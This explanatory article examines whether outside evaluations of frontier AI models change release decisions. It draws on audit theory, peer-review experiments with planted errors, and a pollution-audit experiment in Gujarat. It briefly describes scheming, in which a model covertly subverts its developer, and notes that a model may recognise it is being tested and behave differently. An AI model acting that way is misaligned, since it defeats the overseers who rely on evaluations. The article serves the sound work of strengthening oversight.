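# Can third-party AI evaluations avoid becoming rubber stamps?

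## What outside evaluation is and when it counts as a formality

Third-party AI evaluation is the examination of an AI model, or of the company that developed it, by an organisation outside that company. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and the few companies that train them. These companies test their own models before release. Outside evaluators repeat some of those tests, run others of their own design, and occasionally read internal documents. Many developers say in their safety policies that they use outside evaluators where appropriate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2026 Illinois statute now require third-party checks.

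The case for outside evaluation rests on developers' incentives and secrecy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer has to judge whether its model is safe enough while competing on speed, capability and market position, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Much of the evidence is also confidential, often for good reason, so the public cannot check the company's account from what it publishes. An outsider with access can do some of that checking for everyone else. However, there is a worry, familiar from other industries, that an outside check may make a company more credible without changing anything it does.

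### What evaluators examine, and when

Evaluators most often measure a model's capabilities, especially those that would be dangerous in the wrong hands or without supervision. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies how well models work on their own, reported that it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR did not have enough hard tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities, so it relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

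Behaviour is separate from capability, since a model that can deceive its users may do so often or never. Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developer in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

Evaluators also test safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer puts around a capable model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual order. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can take part at either stage, and they often test safeguards by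 attacking them with the tricks a malicious user would try.

Finally, an evaluator can examine the company: how it monitors models in internal use, who decides on a release, and how it reasons from test results to that decision. METR did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report and other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

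The timing of an evaluation limits what it can affect. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint, the last saved version of the model, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer may have been using the model internally for a long time. Some evaluations happen after release and need nobody's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its recent model evaluations as partnerships with the developer, but lists its June 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. Tests of models that are already publicly available may inform users and legislators, but they cannot change how those models were released.

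### Who the evaluators are

Nonprofits do much of the specialist work. Besides METR, they include Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting how models behave, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues described Apollo Research as a nonprofit in January 2026, though its website now also promotes a product, Watcher.

Governments have their own evaluators. The British one started building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The American one, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center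 for AI safety* (2026), reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. Later that month, however, the centre sought public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Commercial firms are the newest large entrants. In September 2026, the consultancy Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, including their alignment and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for a period, with access close to an employee's.

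Nonprofits and firms that do outside evaluations depend heavily on the developers' consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the following terms loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. *Verification* confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Assessment* covers evaluation, verification or both. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's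 activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

Brundage and colleagues set a demanding standard for frontier AI auditing. Outsiders must verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. By that definition, METR's 38 tasks were only an evaluation, since they measured something but had no pass mark. METR's review of the risk report was much closer to an audit, because Anthropic had made claims in it that could turn out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing that fully met their definition did not yet exist, although they counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

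Readers who hear that outsiders "evaluated" a model may assume that it could have failed, even when nobody has defined failure. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing are frequently implicit. Outsiders also don't always check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for third parties: confirming the developer's own assessment, testing its safety claims by different methods, and providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Experts in the third role may do excellent work, but the Forum describes that role as less about evaluating safety claims.

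### Checking as ceremony

Sociology has had a theory of empty checking since at least 1977, when John Meyer and Brian Rowan published a paper on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They tried to explain why organisations in quite different lines of work end up with the same departments, plans and procedures. They argued that organisations adopt the structures that society takes as signs of a properly run organisation, because those signs bring legitimacy, and legitimacy brings resources. These structures often fit the daily work badly, so organisations decouple the two. They keep the formal structure on display while staff work as they see fit, and everyone avoids inspecting closely enough to expose the gap, so inspection becomes ceremonial too.

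Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could not watch all the teaching and treatment directly, so they checked whether each organisation had control procedures and whether its paperwork showed that staff had followed them. Organisations learned to produce procedures that auditors could check. The audits reassured outsiders, who sometimes learned little about the work itself.

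A risk report is the kind of document Power had in mind, and an evaluator who checked only whether its conclusions followed from its premises would be performing the ritual he describes. METR asked for more than that, and disagreed with part of what it read. Neither Power nor Meyer and Rowan give a rate at which checks turn out empty, and their accounts do not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. They explain how a check can survive for years without affecting anything, because it produces trust. Brundage and colleagues cite Power's book among research showing that audits make an organisation's claims more credible, an effect that would appear whether or not the audit deserved the trust.

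### A counterfactual test

An evaluation is a formality, or rubber stamp, if the same release would have gone ahead even if there had been a serious flaw. This is a better criterion than how hard the evaluator worked, because a team can spend weeks on careful experiments that nobody consults.

"The same release" means the same model, on the same date, with the same safeguards and open to the same users. A delay, a new filter or a restriction on access counts as a difference. A "serious flaw" is one that should matter under the developer's own published safety policy, so the test doesn't depend on the critic's private standard.

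Nobody can observe the release that would have happened without the evaluation, so the test needs indirect evidence. Brundage and colleagues offer some, reporting that British and American government testers found safety problems before release and that developers then addressed them. A few such cases are enough to show that outside evaluation isn't always a formality, but not to estimate how often it is.

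The answer also depends on which decision is meant. METR's review of Anthropic's report, published in November, covered models as they stood in mid-July. It came too late to change what Anthropic had already decided about those models, though it may well affect the next decision. A developer might also have caught a flaw itself and changed the release anyway, so an evaluator deserves credit only for flaws that would otherwise have remained in the release.

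### Four steps from flaw to decision

For an outside evaluation to act on a flaw, the flaw must lie within its scope, the evaluator must find it, the evaluator must report it to someone who can respond, and the developer must act. Each step matters only if the ones before it succeeded, so the overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(release changes because of the flaw) = P(in scope) × P(found, if in scope) × P(reported, if found) × P(acted on, if reported)

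The steps and numbers in this example are this reference's own illustration and don't come from any study. If 70% of 1,000 serious flaws are in scope, evaluators have a chance to find 700. If they find 30% of those, they find 210. If 80% of those findings reach someone who can respond, 168 remain. If developers act on half of those, 84 of the original 1,000 flaws change a release.

| Case | In scope | Found | Reported | Acted on | Product |
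|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.084 |
| Detection doubled | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.168 |
| Developers act on every report | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.168 |
| Perfect detection | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 at every step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 |

Doubling the detection rate doubles the result. Persuading developers to act on everything they hear would also double it, and needs no new science. If the other steps stay the same, even a perfect detector raises the result only to 0.28. An evaluation that scores 0.8 at each step still misses more than half of the flaws, and reaching 0.9 overall would take about 0.974 at every step. If any step scores zero for a particular flaw, the evaluation is a formality for that flaw.

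Evaluations have failed at particular steps, including the choice of scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to cover too little to change employers' behavior much.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides data on the last step, whether the developer acts. Stephen Casper and colleagues searched 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. The remaining 14% would be the wrong figure to use in the formula, because the chance that a developer acts is probably higher.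 The study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the public cannot tell how often that happened.

Combining rates from different sources can be misleading. The formula's detection rate covers only flaws that are in scope, and its reporting rate covers only flaws that evaluators found. These flaws may be unusual. A developer that suspects a weakness can steer the scope away from it, leaving the evaluator with flaws that are easier to find. A high detection rate on those would be little evidence that the evaluation catches the most important flaws.

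### Deterrence, false alarms and pass rates

The product covers only flaws that exist when the evaluator arrives, but developers may also fix faults earlier because they expect a check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the prospect of independent review could encourage earlier investment in safeguards, and *Audit Cards* (2025) names making development practices more responsive as one purpose of audits. Neither is a measurement of the effect, which could still be larger than anything in the table. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models would have a serious flaw, and that developers fix half of those models before the evaluation because they expect a check. Deterrence would then prevent 100 flawed releases, while the evaluation itself, at 0.084, would change about eight of the remaining 100.

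Weak evaluations can deter developers for a while, but the effect may fade once a developer has been through several and has some idea of how much they miss and how little follows from a bad result. Publishing the results might preserve some of this effect even where nobody can block a release, since a developer may fear the embarrassment.

The product also leaves out false alarms. If developers always gave way, an evaluator who objected to every model would score 1.0 on any flaw but would be useless, because the objections would carry no information about the models. Judging an evaluation therefore requires comparing the chance that a release changes when a flaw is present with the chance that it changes when there is none. Needless delays also cost money, and after several of them a developer has reason to discount the next warning.

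This is why a high pass rate proves so little. If careful developers submit 1,000 releases, 20 of them seriously flawed, a strict evaluation that stops 18 of those and raises no false alarms passes 982, or 98.2%. If careless developers submit 1,000 releases, 200 of them seriously flawed, an evaluation that works at the starting values in the table changes about 17 and passes 983, or 98.3%. An outsider couldn't tell the two cases apart by pass rate, yet two flawed models reach the public in the first and about 183 in the second. A low pass rate doesn't prove rigour either, since an evaluator who rejected one model in five at random would pass 80% without detecting anything.

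Telling such cases apart requires knowing how many flaws there were to begin with. Nobody knows that for a real model, but an experimenter who plants the flaws knows exactly how many there are. Researchers have tested peer reviewers at scientific journals this way.

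## How many planted errors peer reviewers catch

In peer review, a journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few experts, who advise whether to publish it. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have tested reviewers by planting errors in a real or invented paper, sending it out for review, and counting how many of the errors the reviewers mention.

The most detailed of these experiments was run at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, so reviewers from any specialty could follow them. Reviewers got the journal's usual guidance and three weeks for each paper, and they knew the papers were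 part of a study.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the 607 reviewers in the trial found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Not everyone reviewed every paper, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, puts the number of reviewers at between 418 and 522 for each. It also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so an editor who relied on one reviewer could do much better or much worse than the average.

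The small rise from the first paper to the third may be partly due to dropout. Reviewers who left the trial after one paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued. Fewer than half of the reviewers Schroter and colleagues considered took part, so the volunteers may have been keener than the journal's usual reviewers.

Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often in all three papers. This flaw lets something other than chance decide who gets which treatment, and courses on reading medical trials teach students to look for it early. Even so, under 40% of reviewers who did not recommend rejection identified it, compared with over 60% of those who did. Reviewers did worst on errors about the study's context. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should not assume reviewers will detect most major errors.

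### What training changed

The *BMJ* experiment also tested training for reviewers. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package by post, and a control group received no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

Two to three months later, reviewers who had used the package found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors in the second paper, and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96. The control group found 2.13, roughly one fewer. About six months after that, the averages on the third paper were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the first review and for multiple comparisons.

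The gap narrowed between the second paper and the third because the control group improved more than the trained reviewers. The trained reviewers' averages also rose, which suggests they hadn't forgotten what they had learned. The control group may have improved through practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier for untrained readers to see. The study's design can't separate these explanations, but either way the advantage from training was small and short-lived.

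Training had a more lasting effect on recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Training may have made reviewers more willing to recommend rejecting a paper for the errors they did see, which is useful when the paper is bad. The experiment included no sound papers, so it can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more of those.

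About four-fifths of the people trained had expected their reviews to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials of training at biomedical journals and found no improvement in the quality of reviewers' reports.

### Two earlier experiments

An experiment before Schroter's also found low detection rates. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received mentioned an average of two weaknesses. An early account of the experiment in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997) gave the range as zero to five.

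Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers found more weaknesses if they had to sign their reports or did not know who had written the paper. Neither made a significant difference. One group received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know it was part of a study. That group did no better or worse than a matching group that did know, which is some evidence that the low scores were not caused by reviewers making little effort because they knew it was a study. However, the group was small, with only 37 reports.

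In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The paper described a placebo-controlled trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied identified about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

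Of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation, 15 advised the journal to accept the paper, 67 to ask for revisions and 117 to reject it.

### Do error counts understate judgement?

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected to this way of judging reviewers in a letter to *Times Higher Education* in 2015. She had been an unwitting subject in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments, probably Godlee's, since the details match. She had told the editor that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to write a fuller list, which nobody requested. She suspected that many reviewers would also "hole the paper below the waterline" and go back to work. An experimenter would score her as missing five of the eight errors, even though she had given the editor everything needed for the decision.

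Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their reviewers might have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject a paper. This is a good objection, and the reviewers' recommendations allow a partial test of it. If early stopping explained most of the low counts, reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than those who recommended revision, because authors need a full list to revise. Baxt and colleagues found the opposite. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who recommended revision and 17% for those who recommended acceptance. In the *BMJ* trial, too, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors.

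This doesn't prove that nobody stopped early. Reviewers who notice more faults are more likely to reject, and some who rejected may have noticed faults they didn't report. The 39% therefore probably understates how many faults those reviewers could see. But early stopping cannot excuse the 82 reviewers, 41% of those who gave Baxt a recommendation, who thought the invented paper worth publishing as it stood or after revision. It also cannot excuse the quarter of untrained *BMJ* reviewers who did not recommend rejecting the second paper. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right answer for papers that bad, so these reviewers made the wrong recommendation as well as missing errors.

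Still, the reviewers' verdicts were much better than their error lists. If two reviewers each independently have a 75% chance of recommending rejection, the editor will get at least one such recommendation about 94% of the time.

That verdict was unusually easy to reach in these experiments because the papers contained so many errors. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine major errors, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. With only one major error in the paper, the chance falls to 29%, or somewhat higher if reviewers in the experiments were stopping early. Greenhalgh's defence is therefore strongest for papers with many errors and much weaker for a good paper with one fatal flaw. A frontier AI model that works well in most respects but is dangerous in one resembles the good paper.

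### Results that reviewers welcome

Reviewers may also search less hard for errors when they like the result. Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a fabricated trial report that differed only in the main finding. One treatment did better in the positive version, while the other version reported no difference. They submitted the versions to two orthopaedic journals, which randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers, and 210 sent back reports.

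According to Science News' *Journal bias*, each version contained five deliberate errors that took careful reading to find. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one, or about 17% and 8% of the errors. They recommended publication for 80.0% of the no-difference papers and 97.3% of the positive ones. They also scored the methods section higher when the result was positive, 8.24 against 7.53. EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, points out in a summary that the two methods sections were identical.

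The low detection rates partly reflect how subtle the errors were, so they do not show that orthopaedic reviewers were worse than those at the *BMJ*, who caught 29%. The difference between the two versions of the paper is more informative, because both contained the same errors and reviewers were about half as likely to comment on them in the version with the favourable result. One plausible explanation is that readers look for what went wrong when a result disappoints them but see no need to explain a pleasing one.

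The usual size of this bias remains uncertain. Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz later put a dummy abstract among the real submissions to a 2015 conference to test whether statistical significance affected reviewers' ratings. Discover magazine reported that reviewers did prefer significant results, but that the preference was not huge.

### What extra reviewers add

One way to raise a low detection rate is to use more reviewers. If each reviewer independently finds an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.29, three reviewers would find 64% of errors (1 − 0.71³), and seven would find just over 90%.

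That calculation assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, which the *BMJ* results contradict. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any given error in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half.

| Reviewers | All errors at 29% | Easy errors at 60% | Hard errors at 10% | Easy and hard combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 19% | 52% |
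| 3 | 64% | 94% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 82% | 99% | 41% | 70% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99% | 65% | 83% |

When some errors are easy to find and others are hard, three reviewers find 94% of the easy ones and 27% of the hard ones. A single reviewer finds more errors in this mixed case than when all errors are equally hard to find (35% against 29%), but three reviewers find fewer. Reviewers added after that mostly find the easy errors again, and it would take 22 reviewers to find 90% of the hard ones.

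Real errors do vary this much in difficulty. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of one published heart study. The study contained 39, all made by its original authors. On average, readers found 4.7% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Half the readers were medical students, but the median number found by everyone else was also zero.

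None of the 260 readers noticed that the paper's figures implied a patient with a heart failure rating of −24.8 on a scale from one to four. If each reader had independently had the same 4.7% chance of noticing each contradiction, the chance of all 260 missing any particular one would have been about four in a million. Even the contradiction that readers noticed most often was missed by 82% of them.

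A smaller group of more practised readers shows the same pattern. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist checked their findings. Of the 479 discrepancies the team agreed on, only one of the three readers found 299, two found 78, and all three found 69. The senior scientist found the other 33.

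This could be read as an argument for more reviewers, since only one reader found each of most of the discrepancies, and without that reader they would have been missed. If the readers worked independently and all discrepancies were equally hard to find, the expected number found by all three could not exceed the square of the number found by exactly two, divided by three times the number found by only one. That limit is 78² ÷ (3 × 299), or about seven, however much the readers differ in skill. All three readers actually found 69, about ten times as many. Some discrepancies must have been far easier to find than others, or the readers must have shared habits that led them to the same places.

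Adding a different kind of reviewer helps more than adding another of the same kind. In the mixed example, if a specialist who finds 60% of the hard errors but only 10% of the easy ones replaces one of the three reviewers, the team's detection rate falls from 94% to 86% for easy errors but rises from 27% to 68% for hard ones.

Some evidence from journals suggests that specialist reviewers improve papers. Bruce and colleagues found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final papers by 0.58 standard deviations, though this estimate rests on only two trials. In a later trial by Cobo and colleagues, an extra reviewer checked papers against reporting guidelines. About 43% of those papers improved, compared with 20% under conventional review alone. The main comparison, of average quality, was less certain because its confidence interval just included zero. Authors also followed the conventional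 reviewers' suggestions more than the extra reviewer's, so some of the extra reviewer's findings probably never reached the published papers.

### Checklists and false alarms

Most experiments with planted errors count only what reviewers miss, and seldom say how often a reviewer objects to something that is fine.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues measured both in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial, gave them a short online course, and had each check one manuscript with a tool that turned reporting guidelines into yes-or-no questions. The team compared these answers, and comments from the journals' own reviewers on the same manuscripts, with the judgement of pairs of experienced specialists.

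The novices flagged 86% of the items that the authors had reported incompletely, but also 39% of the items that were complete. The journals' reviewers flagged 20% of the incomplete items and 23% of the complete ones, so an editor could not tell from their complaints whether anything was missing.

They did better on a more serious fault, where authors had changed a trial's main outcome from the one they had registered. Ordinary reviewers noticed 11% of these switches and raised false alarms in 2% of other papers. The novices noticed 61% and raised false alarms in 23%. Ordinary reviewers' objections were therefore more trustworthy, but novices with the checklist caught far more switches, leaving someone else to separate them from the false alarms.

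The comparison slightly overstates the checklist's benefit, because the novices had a list of exactly the items the researchers would score and the journals' reviewers did not. Missing information is also easier to find than a flaw in reasoning. Bruce and colleagues found no improvement in final papers from using checklists. Even so, people with no experience and a 30-minute limit found most of what experienced reviewers had missed, because the checklist prompted them to look.

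Adding reviewers increases false alarms as well as detections. If three novices worked independently at these rates and the editor accepted every flag, they would catch 99.7% of the incomplete items but also wrongly flag 77% of the complete ones.

### Language models as error-finders

Language models can read a paper many times at little cost, so they are an obvious candidate for the extra reviewer. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used models to plant errors that undermined a main claim in peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. They then asked five leading models of the time to find the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, identifying the planted error 39.1% of the time when it could name ten suspect passages in a paper.

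This is higher than the 29% at the *BMJ*, but the errors were different and *BMJ* reviewers did not have to supply ten guesses. Presumably, at least some of the other nine passages were sound.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported, or about one in 16, matched a known one. If a person needs ten minutes to check each report, finding one confirmed error takes more than two and a half hours. Some of the unmatched reports may have been genuine errors that nobody had recorded, so the rate of false alarms could be lower than these figures suggest.

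Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same error twice. Repeated runs therefore catch more errors, but each one also produces new false alarms.

Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, and both detection rates are probably out of date.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

These detection rates do not carry over to AI evaluation, because experiments on medical reviewers can't measure what share of a model's flaws an AI evaluator finds. The 30% detection rate in the worked example of the four-step chain is close to the *BMJ* figure only by coincidence. The reasons reviewers miss errors may still apply to AI evaluators.

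Inattention is one reason reviewers miss errors. Cole and colleagues told their readers to examine the tables and figures for contradictions, but only 30% reported doing so for both of the paper's main tables. Many read for the conclusions instead, as they normally would. An evaluator with a long risk report and a deadline could easily do the same, though an AI evaluator may have a paid team, while peer reviewers usually work alone in their spare time.

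Shared blind spots are a greater worry, because a larger team doesn't remove them. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were best at spotting a flaw their training emphasises. AI evaluators who have learned from one another and run similar tests may also find and miss the same flaws. A developer that hires three such organisations would catch fewer flaws than the formula for independent reviewers predicts, and would probably gain more from hiring one that works differently.

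The largest difference is that evaluators can run experiments, whereas reviewers mostly read. A reviewer who suspects that a trial's randomisation was biased can ask about it in a comment, but an evaluator who suspects that a safeguard is weak can attack it and see whether it fails. Testing should help evaluators catch more flaws, and it should reduce false alarms even more, because a successful attack is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

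On the other hand, reviewers can read a whole paper, including every planted error, but evaluators cannot try every request a model might receive. A model's worst behaviour may appear only in response to a few unusual requests. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It is therefore hard to say whether to expect evaluators to find a larger or smaller share of flaws than reviewers do. The comparison is closest when evaluators review a developer's written argument, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

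Emerson's result needs the most care when applied to AI evaluations. In a journal, the welcome result is that a treatment works, but in an AI evaluation it depends on whom the evaluator hopes to please. A developer about to release a model wants to hear that it is safe, so an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to accept that answer. An evaluator who depends on public attention, or on donors worried about AI, may find an alarming result more welcome and check it less carefully.

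## Choosing and paying the evaluator

In most industries that rely on outside checks, the organisation being checked chooses the checker, pays the fee and receives the report. Companies buy audits of their own accounts this way, and most large borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, gives the checker reasons to please the client even if nobody offers a bribe.

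### How payment can bend a result

A developer can influence an evaluation before testing begins by choosing who does it. Suppose that three in ten evaluators would pass a model with a particular flaw, because their methods are weak in that area or their standards are low. A developer that picked one evaluator at random would get a pass 30% of the time. A developer that sounded out four and hired the most lenient would get a pass 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), even though no evaluator had changed its standards. If lenient evaluators keep winning the work, after a few years the stricter ones may relax their standards or leave the business.

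Once hired, an evaluator has a financial incentive to keep the client. Suppose an unfavourable report would cost it five more years of work at a profit of $1 million a year, and a softened report has a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty for softening would then have to exceed $100 million for honesty to be more profitable. Most evaluators have scruples and don't reason like this, but the example shows that a small risk of exposure does little to offset the incentive to keep a steady client.

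A client can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai has a commercial interest here, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but the problem is real. Such a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate, and so can softened wording. If a safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attacks, the evaluator can write that it failed nearly a third of the time or that it stopped most attacks, and a client who sees the draft will prefer the second version.

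### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the client.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

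Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required samples. The regulator expected false figures and barely reviewed the reports. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

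The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, which changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
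- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with measurements a second team took soon afterwards.

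| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Under the old system, auditors had favoured readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. At the reformed plants, 39% of auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

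Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the reformed system than at the others. Better auditors replacing worse ones therefore can't explain the result.

### What happened to the pollution

In a separate emissions survey about six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

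The effects varied widely. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated average effect, though the researchers had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine.

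The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave plants slightly over the limit.

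### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't be used to work out how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would not have worked alone. Without back-checks, an auditor who got a higher fee could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. The old fee would not have covered the cost of sampling, even with random assignment.

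The evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when accuracy pay began. That looks like an effect of the bonus, but something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a back-check on one of their clients, which suggests that they responded to the risk of getting caught.

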